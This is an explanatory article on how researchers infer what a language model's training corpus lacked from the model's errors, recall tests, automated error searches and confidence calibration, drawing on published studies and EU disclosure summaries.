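# Inferring what a training corpus is missing from how a model behaves

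## What does it mean for a training corpus to be missing something?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text, and it learns nearly everything it can do from existing text. Its corpus is the text its developer uses in the first and largest stage of training. Most developers keep the corpus private, so researchers, regulators and ordinary users try to work out what it contained and, which is harder, what it lacked. They do this by studying the finished model's behaviour, including its errors, confidence, vocabulary, handling of dates and the text it writes without direction.

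Suppose a teacher in Brittany asks Claude Opus 5, a model that the American company Anthropic released in July 2026, for the plot of a little-known Breton novel from the 1920s. The model answers in fluent Breton, with a heroine, a shipwreck and a year of publication, but all of it is wrong. A fluent, specific, false answer given as fact is called a confabulation (most papers say "hallucination"). The teacher would like to know whether the corpus was missing the novel, or perhaps most of Breton literature. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) lists Breton, along with Basque and Korean, among the languages with "comparably lower volumes" of text, but gives no amounts. So the corpus held some Breton, but the teacher can't find out from the summary whether any of it concerned this novel.

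### How a model takes in its corpus

A model takes in and produces text as tokens. A common word is usually one token, while a rare word is split into several, so a sentence in English tends to take fewer tokens than the same sentence in Breton.

During pretraining, the model predicts each token in the corpus from the text before it, assigning a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The training program then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that the token that came next would have received a slightly higher probability. The penalty for a single token is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the correct token. This penalty is 0.69 when *p* is 0.5 and 4.6 when *p* is 0.01. Pretraining aims to lower the average penalty across the corpus.

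Next-token training doesn't store a list of facts or a record of where each came from, and it doesn't leave a blank where the corpus had nothing. The model's probabilities for the next token always add up to one, so some token is always the most likely. After "the novel appeared in", the model will usually produce a year, whether or not the corpus contained the right one.

Post-training is everything after pretraining that turns this text predictor into an assistant. Alignment training is the part of it that aims at honesty, safety and good conduct. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents the whole sequence for a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory. Ai2 pretrained the models on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then trained them on 100 billion tokens meant to strengthen code, mathematics and general knowledge (a stage it calls midtraining),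 and then on 50 or 100 billion more to accustom them to long documents. Post-training had three steps: imitation of example answers, training on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning, in which the model's own attempts earn a reward when they succeed. Ai2 also put instructions and worked reasoning into midtraining to prepare the models for post-training, so a habit that appears before post-training may not have come from the web.

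How often a model is trained on a text also depends on the data mixture, the share of the corpus that comes from each kind of source, which developers adjust. *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (Chen, Miao and colleagues, 2026) describes a common rule for sampling scarce languages more often. If a language makes up a fraction *p* of the available text, the developer samples it in proportion to *p*^(1/*T*), where *T* is a "temperature" above 1. Several multilingual models have used *T* = 3.33, which raises a language with 1 percent of a two-language collection to about 20 percent of the training text. The increase comes from repeating the same pages, so if no Breton page in the collection mentions a particular novel, sampling Breton more often does not add a mention of it.

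### Kinds of gap, and where they lie

A gap is something that the corpus lacked, or held so rarely that the model could not learn it. In the simplest case, the text is entirely absent because it never existed in digital form, it appeared after the developer stopped collecting, or the crawler (the program that gathers web pages) could not reach it. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), for instance, describes a crawler that respects website owners' opt-outs and cannot bypass paywalls. Anything that exists only behind a paywall has to enter the corpus another way, such as through a partnership with the publisher.

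Rarity is probably more common, and it is a matter of degree. A single mention of the Breton novel among trillions of tokens may leave no usable trace, while a thousand mentions probably will. How many are needed depends on the size of the model and how clearly the mentions state the information. Anthropic's *Understanding knowledge gaps in AI models*, a short tutorial for customers, describes a model's knowledge as thin on anything "rare, recent, or niche".

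Text can also be in the corpus but be useless to the model. Ettinger and colleagues automatically converted a large collection of scientific PDFs to plain text, and any such conversion can run the columns of a table together. A wrong date that one website copies from another does more harm, because the model learns the error and repeats it as consistently as it would a correct date.

Text can also be missing because the developer deliberately removed it. OpenAI filters for quality and safety, reduces personal information, drops duplicates and excludes some sites with a record of piracy. It also uses other models to generate text for languages, domains and tasks where data is "comparatively scarce", so a subject can be almost absent from the human writing in a corpus and still get decent coverage. The right repair depends on which of these happened. More crawling helps when text is absent,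 does nothing when the filter will remove the text again, and can make matters worse when most of what is online about a subject is wrong.

Gaps also differ in what they are gaps in.

| Level | An example of a gap at that level |
|---|---|
| Fact | The year in which one novel appeared |
| Subject | Breton literature between the wars |
| Language | Breton itself, in amounts that would teach its grammar |
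| Period | Events after the developer stopped collecting text |
| Token | A vocabulary entry that hardly ever came up in training |
| Kind of behaviour | Writers who admit that they do not know something |

A corpus can have a gap at one level without having one at the next. It may have a lot of French writing about Brittany but very little in Breton, in which case the teacher might have got a better answer by asking in French.

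The last row is the hardest to study, because nobody can search a corpus for a behaviour the way they can for a name. There is some evidence that behaviour can be linked to training text. Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* reports on researchers who traced Olmo's social reasoning to its training data and found that dialogue-rich writing about people and their relationships had an outsized influence. But even if a kind of text contributes to a skill, a model weak in that skill didn't necessarily lack the text. Chen and colleagues suggest that a training mixture heavy in narrow or biased sources may complicate later safety training, though they present this as an expectation, not a measured result.

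### What an investigator has to work with

Most people can see only a model's text output. They can ask questions, rephrase them, and count the errors. Text alone can still be informative. *LLMSurgeon* (Luo, Cui and colleagues, 2026) uses it to estimate the broad make-up of whole corpora.

Some services also return token probabilities. An investigator can then see whether the right year was almost as probable as the model's answer or far less probable, and can compute the probability the model assigns to a given passage. Many methods of membership inference, which test whether a particular text was in the corpus, use these probabilities.

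Published weights allow much more. Anyone with the hardware can run any text through the model, inspect its internal activity and train it further. If the developer has also released the base model (the version before post-training), an investigator can compare the two to see what post-training changed. Not every developer releases one. Ettinger and colleagues point out that Qwen 3 32B, a strong model with public weights, has no released base version.

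The fullest access is to the corpus itself, where a researcher can check a suspected gap by searching the text. The search still requires care, because looking for exact words misses paraphrases, translations and variant spellings.

### From a failure back to its cause

Training leads from corpus to behaviour, and the investigator has to travel the other way. The trouble is that other causes produce the same wrong answer:

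- The model may be too small to retain what its corpus contained.
- It may have stored the fact and fail to recall it when the question takes an unfamiliar form.
- Post-training may have suppressed an answer that the model could otherwise give.
- The test may be bad, with an ambiguous question, an outdated answer key or a grader that rejects correct replies.

How much a failure proves depends on how common these causes are beside real gaps. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for reasoning from evidence to causes, gives the arithmetic:

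P(gap | failure) = P(failure | gap) × P(gap) ÷ [P(failure | gap) × P(gap) + P(failure | no gap) × P(no gap)]

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model fails on 95 percent of the questions whose answers were missing from its corpus and on 20 percent of those whose answers were present. If 30 percent of the answers were missing, as one might guess for Breton novels, the probability that a failure reflects a gap is 0.67. If only 5 percent were missing, as might hold for French history, the probability falls to 0.20. So a wrong answer that is fair evidence of a gap in Breton novels would be poor evidence of one in French history. The probability depends mostly on the share of answers that were missing and the failure rate on answers that were present, and outsiders know neither number for a closed model.

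A correct answer is ambiguous too, because a model that gives the right year may have guessed it, inferred it from something else, or looked it up with a search tool.

### What developers disclose

An alternative to inference is to ask the developer, and European law now requires developers to disclose part of the answer. Under Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act, every provider of a general-purpose model must publish a summary of its training content using a fixed template. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, while providers of older ones have until 2 August 2027. The Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce it on 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers must report the size of each type of data, the large public datasets, the names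 of crawlers and, for all but small firms, the top 10 percent of crawled domains. The summary is mainly meant to help copyright holders and others exercise their rights, and the Commission limited the detail to protect trade secrets.

Providers were slow to comply. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) reports an exhaustive search that found five summaries by 12 January 2026, none of them from a major provider. By early December, *GPAI Training Transparency*, a running survey by the same Dublin research group, the AI Accountability Lab, had counted 80. The group could find no summary for another 46 models that seemed to need one.

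Most of the published summaries give little detail. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI ticks the box for "more than 10 trillion tokens" of text, and the next box down covers everything from 1 billion to 10 trillion. It names one dataset, Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Its one sentence on languages claims "strong English coverage" and "substantial representation across EU official languages", which doesn't show whether the data includes languages without that status, such as Breton. The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) criticized most providers in August for not stating which version of Common Crawl they had used, and noted that none had indicated which specific websites it crawled. The lab gives the GPT-6 Astra summary a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, while Apertus, a Swiss model with public training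 data, gets an A and an A+. California has its own disclosure law, and PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) found the first filings from OpenAI and Anthropic similarly general.

Better compliance would help rightsholders more than it would help the teacher. A complete list of sources and domains would narrow the search, but it would not show how many pages discussed one novel or which of those pages a filter removed.

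### Models whose corpus is public

Methods for detecting gaps in a training corpus need to be tested on models whose corpus can be checked, such as those with public training data. Ettinger and colleagues call these models fully open, to distinguish them from open-weight models, whose developers release the trained model but not its training data.

The first is OLMo with Dolma, both from Ai2. For Olmo 3, the current large version, Ettinger and colleagues published both the exact mix of tokens that the model trained on and the pool of 9 trillion cleaned tokens that the mix was drawn from. An investigator should search the mix, because the model never trained on documents that are only in the pool. It may have trained on a document in the mix several times.

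Pythia, a suite from 2023, trained on a collection called the Pile. Wiggers (2026), in *Introducing Olmicro*, describes it as one of the most widely used suites of its kind, partly because its makers saved copies of the models at intermediate points in training, so that researchers can watch when a model memorises something. (Olmicro itself, which Ai2 released on 30 November 2026, is a newer suite in the same spirit, with five models of 275 million to 2.7 billion weights.)

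nanochat is a compact training project that the researcher Andrej Karpathy published in 2025. Its original recipe pretrains on FineWeb-Edu, a public set of web pages that the company Hugging Face selected for educational value. A small nanochat model is cheap enough that a researcher can leave a subject out on purpose, train from scratch and see what changes.

Some developers publish the proportions of their training data that come from each source, but not the text itself. Luo and colleagues include LLaMA-1, an early model from Meta, among their test cases because its technical report gives these proportions. They are enough to check an estimate of the data mixture, but not to find out whether the corpus mentioned a particular novel.

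All of these models are also small by current standards. The largest Pythia model has 12 billion weights and the largest Olmo 3 model has 32 billion. A method that works on them may not work on closed models, which are trained on far more text and an undisclosed amount of machine-written data. Public corpora also don't always stay complete. Luo and colleagues left out five of the Pile's domains over copyright, and anyone who searches a copy without those domains could wrongly conclude that Pythia never read something it did.

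## Does a wrong answer show that the fact was missing?

A wrong answer alone doesn't usually show that the fact was missing. Models get rare facts wrong far more often than common ones, so an error is some evidence that the corpus said little about the fact. But models also get wrong many facts that their corpus contained, and for the strongest models these may account for most errors on encyclopedic subjects.

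### Frequency and accuracy

Two studies from late 2022 established the link. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) used software that recognises named people and places to count how many documents in several public corpora were relevant to each of thousands of trivia questions. A document was relevant if it mentioned both the subject of the question and the answer, such as Dante and Florence for a question about Dante's birthplace. BLOOM-176B, a large open model of the time, answered 25 percent of questions correctly when there were around 10 relevant documents and more than 55 percent when there were around 10,000.

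Human annotators who could read the background text did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, which suggests that questions about rare facts aren't inherently harder. The researchers also trained a model with 4.8 billion weights on C4, a filtered web corpus, then deleted every document relevant to a sample of questions (about 30 percent of the corpus) and trained it again. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that had started with many relevant documents but hardly changed on those that had started with few, because the original model had done badly on them too. At that size, a model whose corpus mentioned a fact a handful of times was about as inaccurate as one whose corpus never mentioned it, so an investigator who sees only the answers can't tell these two situations apart.

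Counting documents requires access to the corpus. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (Mallen, Asai and colleagues, 2022) instead uses the monthly views of the subject's Wikipedia page, which also works for closed models. Its PopQA dataset contains 14,000 questions drawn from Wikidata, the database that accompanies Wikipedia. On the 4,000 questions with the least popular subjects, a model with 6 billion weights scored 15 percent and OpenAI's much larger GPT-3 scored 19 percent. Larger models did better mainly on questions about popular subjects.

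They also found that some right answers don't reflect any stored fact. Models did well on questions about countries even when the subject was obscure, probably because a name often suggests a country. When asked for a colour, they tended to give the most common answer, such as red. But their accuracy on the directors of films rose steadily with popularity. Questions about directors and authors, whose names are hard to guess, are therefore better for finding gaps than questions about nationalities.

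A public corpus can give a rough idea of what a private one contains. Kandpal and colleagues compared five corpora and found that ranking trivia questions by number of relevant documents gave nearly the same order in each, with rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.97 (1 would be identical). But most of those questions concerned facts with hundreds or thousands of relevant documents, so the result is weak evidence about obscure subjects, such as a Breton novel that three web pages mention.

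### Questions whose answers were never there

Kandpal and colleagues discarded every question for which they found no relevant document, because their software had probably missed some. Their data therefore can't show how a model answers when the fact was truly absent from its training corpus.

Gu, Jedidi and Lin (2026), in *NanoKnow*, filled this hole using nanochat and its public corpus, FineWeb-Edu. They took 3,610 questions from Natural Questions, a collection of real Google searches with short answers, and sorted them in three steps:

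1. A keyword search picked the 100 best-matching documents out of 97 million.
2. A program checked whether any of them contained the exact words of the answer.
3. A language model read the 256 words on either side of each match and judged whether the passage really answered the question.

The third step removes coincidental matches. For a question about who had won a basketball championship, for example, the search found the correct answer, "South Carolina", in a page about another team losing to South Carolina. The search found the exact words for 73.9 percent of questions, and 66.2 percent of all questions still had a match after the third step. Gu, Jedidi and Lin call these questions supported and the other 33.8 percent unsupported.

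The nanochat model d32, which has 1.9 billion weights, gave exact-match answers to 19.6 percent of the supported questions and 0.8 percent of the unsupported ones. In the larger models, accuracy also rose with frequency, and was more than twice as high for answers the search had confirmed in more than 50 documents as for those it had confirmed in one to five.

The smallest models, called d20, have 561 million weights and scored below half a percent on recall, even for supported questions. Gu, Jedidi and Lin suggest that models of this size lack the capacity to memorise. That may be true, but the d20 models also scored under 3 percent on Natural Questions when given a passage containing the answer, while d32 scored about 50 percent on the same task. The d20 recall scores are therefore poor evidence of what those models memorised.

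The "unsupported" label can also be wrong, because the search covered only 100 documents per question and matched only exact words. In *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) measured how much exact-word searches miss. They labelled mentions of people, places and things throughout English Wikipedia, including indirect ones such as "the team" for the Buffalo Bills. For 66 to 80 percent of the subjects they tested, their index found more genuine mentions than searches for names did.

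The 0.8 percent, which Gu, Jedidi and Lin cite as a sign that their labels are accurate, is a weak check. If all of those correct answers came from mislabelled questions, and d32 answers such questions correctly at its usual rate of 19.6 percent, then about 4 percent of the unsupported questions would be mislabelled. The real share could be twice that or more, because the answers that a search misses are probably rare ones, which d32 gets right less often.

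### How much one answer proves

These figures can replace the invented numbers in the Bayes calculation. Of 1,000 questions like those in Natural Questions, the corpus lacks the answer to 338, and d32 gets 335 of these wrong. The corpus contains the answer to the other 662, and d32 gets 532 of those wrong. So 335 of its 867 wrong answers, or about 39 percent, concern missing facts. The chance of a gap was already 34 percent before d32 answered, so a wrong answer adds very little evidence that the fact was missing.

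A right answer is much stronger evidence than a wrong one. Of the model's about 133 right answers, only three concern facts that the search could not find. A right answer therefore lowers the chance that the fact is missing from 34 percent to about 2 percent.

A wrong answer from d32 is weak evidence that the fact was missing from its corpus, because d32 also gets most of the facts in its corpus wrong. The strength of the evidence depends on the ratio of the two failure rates, which is only 1.2 (99.2 percent for absent facts and 80.4 percent for present ones). If a better model failed on 30 percent of present facts and still failed on 99.2 percent of absent ones, the ratio would be 3.3.

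| | d32 | A model that fails on 30 percent of the facts it has seen |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a gap before the question | 34% | 34% |
| Chance of a gap after a wrong answer | 39% | 63% |
| Chance of a gap after a right answer | 2% | under 1% |

Even as models improve, a wrong answer can still be weak evidence of a gap, because stronger models usually train on much larger corpora that are missing fewer answers. If the corpus lacked only 5 percent of the answers, the chance of a gap after a wrong answer from the better model would be about 15 percent. Stronger models are also better at guessing and at working things out, which makes a right answer less conclusive. A single wrong answer will rarely settle whether the fact was missing unless something else, such as the model's confidence, helps to separate missing facts from present ones.

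### Facts that the model stored but can't recall

The calculation doesn't distinguish between facts in the corpus that the model never learned and facts it learned but can't produce when asked. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for telling them apart using only the model's text output, so the method works on closed models.

The WikiProfile benchmark has 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, each linking two things, such as the band Oasis and the club where it played its first gig. To test whether a model has encoded a fact, the benchmark uses the original passage up to the point where the answer appears, typically about 100 words, and the model has to continue it. In a second version, a direct question replaces the last sentence. The model makes eight attempts at each version. It passes a version if more than half of the gradable attempts are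 correct, and it counts as having encoded the fact if it passes either version.

The recall test omits the passage and has four ordinary questions, all worded differently. Two ask for one end of the link (where did Oasis first play?) and two ask for the other (who first played at the Boardwalk club?). The model must answer all four correctly. It takes the test once with "thinking", meaning text it writes to itself before answering, and once without. The encoding test never allows thinking, because the model might then work out an answer it hadn't stored.

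Each fact then falls into one of five profiles:

| Profile | Encoded? | Recalled without thinking? | Recalled with thinking? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding failure | No | No | No |
| Recall failure | Yes | No | No |
| Recall with thinking | Yes | No | Yes |
| Direct recall | Yes | Yes | Not needed |
| Inference without encoding | No | No | Yes |

Calderon and colleagues tested 13 models and graded more than four million responses. The strongest, including GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro, had encoded 95–98 percent of the facts but failed to recall 25–33 percent without thinking. Thinking recovered 40–65 percent of the facts that such models had encoded but couldn't recall directly, compared with at most 20 percent of the facts they had not encoded. This suggests that thinking mainly helps a model recall what it has already stored.

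The results for obscure facts are the most relevant to finding gaps in a corpus. The researchers compared facts from the least-viewed fifth of Wikipedia pages with facts from the most-viewed fifth. Gemini-3-Pro had encoded 94.5 percent of the obscure facts and 99.5 percent of the popular ones. Of the facts it had encoded, it directly recalled 63.3 percent of the obscure ones and 84.6 percent of the popular ones. So out of 1,000 obscure facts, the model had not encoded about 55, and it had encoded about 347 that it couldn't directly recall. Only about one failure in seven involved a fact that the model had not encoded, and some of those facts were probably in the corpus too.

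Small models encode fewer facts. Gemma 3 with 1 billion weights failed to encode 85 percent of the facts, against 23 percent for the version with 27 billion. The older explanation for errors on rare facts, that the model never learned them, may well have been right for the models of 2022.

Some of the gap between encoding and recall comes from the definitions, since a model needs to pass only one of the two encoding tests but all four recall questions. But the definitions don't explain the whole gap, because GPT-5 still failed on about 17 percent of the facts it had encoded when the question ran in the same direction as the Wikipedia passage. A hundred words of context may also let a model guess some answers, although the researchers tried to screen out such facts.

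A more serious limitation is that Calderon and colleagues chose Wikipedia partly because developers are likely to prioritise it. The 95–98 percent figure therefore describes one of the best-covered parts of any corpus. It is weak evidence about subjects that Wikipedia omits, where one would expect real gaps.

Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, reached a similar conclusion with a different method. When a model answered a question wrongly, they asked it again and supplied the first token of the correct answer for the model to continue. Across 16 open models, this corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors on English questions whose answers were at least two tokens long.

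A model that corrects its error when given the first token of the answer may be guessing from a hint, as someone might guess Paris when told that the host city of the 1900 Olympics starts with "P". To test this, Sok and colleagues gave four of the models either the correct first token or an incorrect one that suited the same type of answer and that the model had rated about equally likely. If the token were only a hint, the models should have continued both with equal confidence. They continued the correct one more confidently in 60 to 67 percent of cases, compared with 50 percent expected by chance. This shows that the models had stored something about many of the answers, but the effect is modest, and some of the corrected errors must have been lucky guesses.

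Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) found in *Thinking to Recall* that thinking before answering helps a model recall simple facts that it otherwise almost never produces. But when the model invents facts while thinking, its final answer is more likely to be wrong. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) shows that reinforcement learning can also improve recall, by teaching a model to reason in ways that bring out facts it has already stored. So an error that disappears in the next version of a model doesn't prove that the developer added the missing text.

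The teacher in Brittany can use the encoding test by pasting in the opening of a library catalogue entry for the novel, stopping just before the year of publication, and having the model continue it several times. If the model keeps giving the right year, the year was very probably in the corpus. If it doesn't, she has ruled out some failures of recall, but the year may still have been in the corpus without the model learning it.

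### Facts that were present but never learned

One way to measure how often a fact must appear before a model learns it is to invent facts, so that no other page mentions them, and insert them into the corpus a known number of times. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) reports doing this with models of 360 million weights. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions rose quickly over the first 300 or so appearances and levelled off at around 1,000. Studies of natural text tend to report slower learning, possibly because they count every document that mentions the right names, including many that never state the fact. When Kandpal and colleagues checked by hand 300 of the documents they had counted as relevant, only a third contained enough information to answer the question.

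A fixed number of appearances is not always enough for a model to learn a fact. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) wrote biographies of 320,000 invented people, each with a birth date, birthplace, university, subject of study and employer, and mixed them into web text. A model with 70 million weights learned almost none of these facts when the biographies made up a quarter of the mixture or less. Accuracy climbed steadily once their share passed 30 percent. At a 20 percent share, accuracy was still close to zero even after training on each biography about 3,000 times.

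Their explanation is that a model has limited storage, and training fills it with whatever reduces the average penalty most. Call the storage *M*. If the penalty on ordinary web text falls with size as *A* × *M*^(−α), where *A* and α are constants, then one more unit of storage spent on web text reduces the penalty by roughly α*A* × *M*^(−α−1). Spent on a single fact, that unit reduces the penalty in proportion to how often the fact comes up in the mixture. The model gains from storing the fact only if this second reduction is larger, which puts the threshold frequency at

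*f* ∝ 1 ÷ *M*^(α+1)

For their web text, Gu, Lyu and colleagues estimated α at 0.283, which predicts an exponent of 1.283. In a separate experiment with biographies of varying frequency, they measured an exponent of 1.152. At the measured value, a model ten times larger can learn facts that are roughly 14 times rarer.

The theory also correctly predicted that discarding some of the facts can increase the number a model learns. A model with 410 million weights learned almost nothing from 1.28 million biographies. When the researchers kept a random half of the biographies but left their share of the training mixture unchanged, each remaining person appeared twice as often, and accuracy rose to 37 percent.

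Gu, Lyu and colleagues expect the jump to be less visible in real corpora, where a source can mix easy and hard material, but they argue that each fact still has its own threshold. Results on PopQA give this some support. In the Llama 2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 families, larger models answered reliably about less popular subjects. If the theory holds, two models could train on the same corpus and only the larger one would answer correctly about the Breton novel. An investigator who tested only the smaller model would wrongly conclude that the corpus lacked this information.

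Whether a model answers correctly also depends on the order of training and the model's design. Gottesman and colleagues trained their models on Wikipedia alone and tested copies saved during training. The largest learned some facts that had appeared fewer than ten times and later lost some that had appeared more than a thousand times. *LongTail-Swap* (Algayres, Saint-James and colleagues, 2025) compared 16 small models, each trained on one of two corpora, of 10 million and 100 million words. Accuracy was steadily lower for rarer words, and the differences between designs were much larger for rare words than for common ones. The same sparse coverage in a corpus can therefore lead to many errors in one model and few in another.

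A model may fail to state a fact even if it retained that fact from training. In their survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) list further obstacles. Tokenizers split rare names into many tokens, which makes the names harder to learn as units. Common settings for generating text also exclude unlikely tokens, which often include the correct token for a rare fact.

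### Searching for errors automatically

Many errors on one subject should be better evidence that it was missing than a single error, but such errors are rarely independent. If they were, then at d32's failure rates the probability of a missing subject would rise from 34 percent to about 81 percent after ten wrong answers in a row. The true figure will be much lower, because when a subject is present but rare, the model may fail on all ten questions for the same reason.

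Automated searches find groups of errors like this on a large scale. *Discovering Knowledge Deficiencies of Language Models on Massive Knowledge Base* (Song, Ding and colleagues, 2025) describes one such method, stochastic error ascent (SEA). It starts with 40 paragraphs chosen at random from across Wikipedia's main categories. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, writes and rephrases multiple-choice questions to produce 25 per paragraph. If the model under test gets more than half of them wrong, SEA marks the paragraph as a source of errors and looks for similar paragraphs among the 28.8 million in its collection. It tests 40 of those, drops any source if the paragraphs found through it turn out to be easy for the model, and repeats until the budget runs out.

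Song and colleagues ran SEA on eight models. On average, the models got 38 percent of SEA's questions wrong, compared with 30 percent of an equal number of questions from AutoBencher, an earlier tool. When the researchers replaced the similar paragraphs with random ones, the error rate barely rose as the search went on, so errors do cluster around related material. A newer system, *ProbeLLM* (2026), uses a tree search to sort errors into recurring types.

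It is much less clear what the groups show about training data. Song and colleagues found that the errors of GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and o1-mini (another OpenAI model) overlapped in culture and the arts. They inferred "a significant gap of training data and training strategies" between o1-mini and the other models because o1-mini's errors spread over five of the 13 categories. They did not check this inference against any corpus, and the models' developers had not published one.

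There are several reasons to doubt that these errors show missing facts. All the questions came from Wikipedia, which was very probably in these models' training data, so many of the errors may be failures of learning or recall. Models in both of the groups that Song and colleagues examined closely also had trouble with dates and chronology, so a cluster of errors in the arts might mean only that articles about the arts contain many dates. Related models can also share errors without sharing a gap in their training data. GPT-4o-mini's results on the questions that SEA had found for GPT-4o correlated with GPT-4o's own at 0.92, which Song and colleagues take as a hint that OpenAI trained the smaller model to imitate the larger one.

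The map of errors also depends on the search. SEA concentrates on the areas where it first finds errors, and according to its paper, the starting paragraphs affect the result. A category may therefore have few recorded errors because the search hardly visited it. SEA also can't find gaps in anything that Wikipedia doesn't cover. One could test whether missing text explains the errors by running SEA on a model with a public corpus, such as Olmo, and counting the documents relevant to each cluster of errors. If the clusters had at least as many relevant documents as subjects on which the model answers well, missing text could not explain the errors.

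## Does a model's confidence fall where its data is thin?

A model's confidence usually falls where its data is thin, but in the assistants that most people use, it falls by much less than accuracy does. A confident answer is therefore poor evidence that the corpus covered the subject well. Confidence is a more reliable guide in base models, which have had no post-training. A theorem also links base models' errors on certain kinds of fact to the share of those facts that the corpus mentioned only once, but an investigator can use the errors to put only a loose limit on that share.

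### Measuring calibration

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Of the answers it gives with 70 percent confidence, about 70 percent should be correct. The usual measure of how far a model departs from this is the expected calibration error (ECE). A tester sorts the answers into groups by confidence, finds the difference between accuracy and average confidence in each group, and averages these differences, giving larger groups more weight:

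ECE = Σ (*n* ÷ *N*) × |*a* − *c*|

The sum runs over the groups. For each group, *n* is the number of answers, *a* is the share that are correct and *c* is the average confidence. *N* is the total number of answers. A perfectly calibrated model scores 0.

A model can have a low average calibration error and still be badly overconfident on rare subjects. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model answers 900 questions about common subjects with 90 percent confidence and gets 92 percent right, and answers 100 about rare subjects with 80 percent confidence and gets 30 percent right. Its ECE is 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.50 = 0.068, which looks low, but on the rare questions alone it is 0.50. The overall ECE can even be zero. If the model were 85 percent confident on every question, and right on 90 percent of the common ones and 40 percent of the rare ones, 850 of its 1,000 answers would be correct,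 which matches its confidence exactly.

Calibration also differs from ranking, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. A model that is 95 percent confident when it is right and 85 percent confident when it is wrong may be badly calibrated, but it ranks its answers perfectly. Researchers measure ranking with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer received more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Ranking matters more for finding gaps, because an investigator can work with confidence that is too high everywhere as long as it drops in the right places.

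### Where a confidence score comes from

The most direct measure of a model's confidence is the probability it gave to the words of its answer. *Popular but Wrong* (Ni, Bi and colleagues, 2025) averages the probabilities of the answer's tokens. Pretraining tends to make these probabilities well calibrated, because it penalizes a model more, on average, for being systematically too sure or too unsure. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reproduces OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which show good calibration before reinforcement learning and worse calibration after it.

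Other models show the same decline. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) reports that word probabilities in open Mistral and Llama models became more concentrated at every stage of post-training, while preference training and reinforcement learning increased confident errors by a factor of up to 13.7. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026), reinforcement learning on mathematics raised the average confidence of Qwen3-8B, and a measure of its overconfidence rose from 0.312 to 0.362. One likely reason is that such training rewards only correct answers, so a lucky guess gets the same reward as a well-founded answer.

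Even base models are calibrated only over short stretches of text. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025) found in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* that base models are too uncertain about the next word, and increasingly so as they write longer passages. Instruction tuning corrects this but leaves the largest models too certain.

An investigator can estimate a model's confidence without access to its probabilities by asking the same question many times and measuring the share of answers that match the most common one, treating different wordings of an answer as the same. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) reports that this share is well calibrated in base models across question-answering tasks, but that both reinforcement learning and reasoning step by step before answering break the calibration.

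Stated confidence is the easiest measure to obtain, since the user only has to ask the model for a percentage. Studies disagree about how reliable it is. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) cites earlier work in which the stated confidence of post-trained models was better calibrated than their word probabilities, though still prone to overconfidence. In tests on scientific questions, *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026) found that instruction-tuned models repeatedly gave a few high scores that did not correlate with accuracy. According to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), models are also significantly more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer presented as the user's.

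*Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) has the most relevant comparison for obscure facts. It includes results on PopQA, a set of questions about subjects ranging from famous to very obscure.

| Type of model | Source of confidence | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned | Word probabilities | 0.41 | 0.83 |
| Instruction-tuned | Stated confidence | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| Reasoning | Word probabilities | 0.30 | 0.88 |
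| Reasoning | Stated confidence | 0.71 | 0.68 |

Every source of confidence estimates was badly calibrated, but word probabilities still ranked right answers above wrong ones fairly well. An investigator who can see these probabilities should use them to find which answers score lowest, rather than trusting the percentages themselves.

### Confidence on rare subjects

In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how a model's stated confidence changes with the popularity of the entity a question asks for. They ranked the PopQA questions by that entity's monthly Wikipedia views and compared the top third with the bottom third. If a model declined to answer, they made it guess.

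| Model | Facts | Accuracy | ECE | Highest possible average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | Common | 60% | 0.073 | 67% |
| GPT-5 mini | Rare | 30% | 0.201 | 50% |
| GPT-4o mini | Common | 54% | 0.264 | 80% |
| GPT-4o mini | Rare | 21% | 0.479 | 69% |

The last column follows from the two before it, because the gap between average confidence and accuracy can't be larger than the ECE. If the models were overconfident at every confidence level, which is likely but not certain, the figures in that column are their actual average confidence. In that case, GPT-5 mini's confidence fell by 17 points between common and rare facts while its accuracy fell by 30, and GPT-4o mini's confidence fell by 11 points while its accuracy fell by 33.

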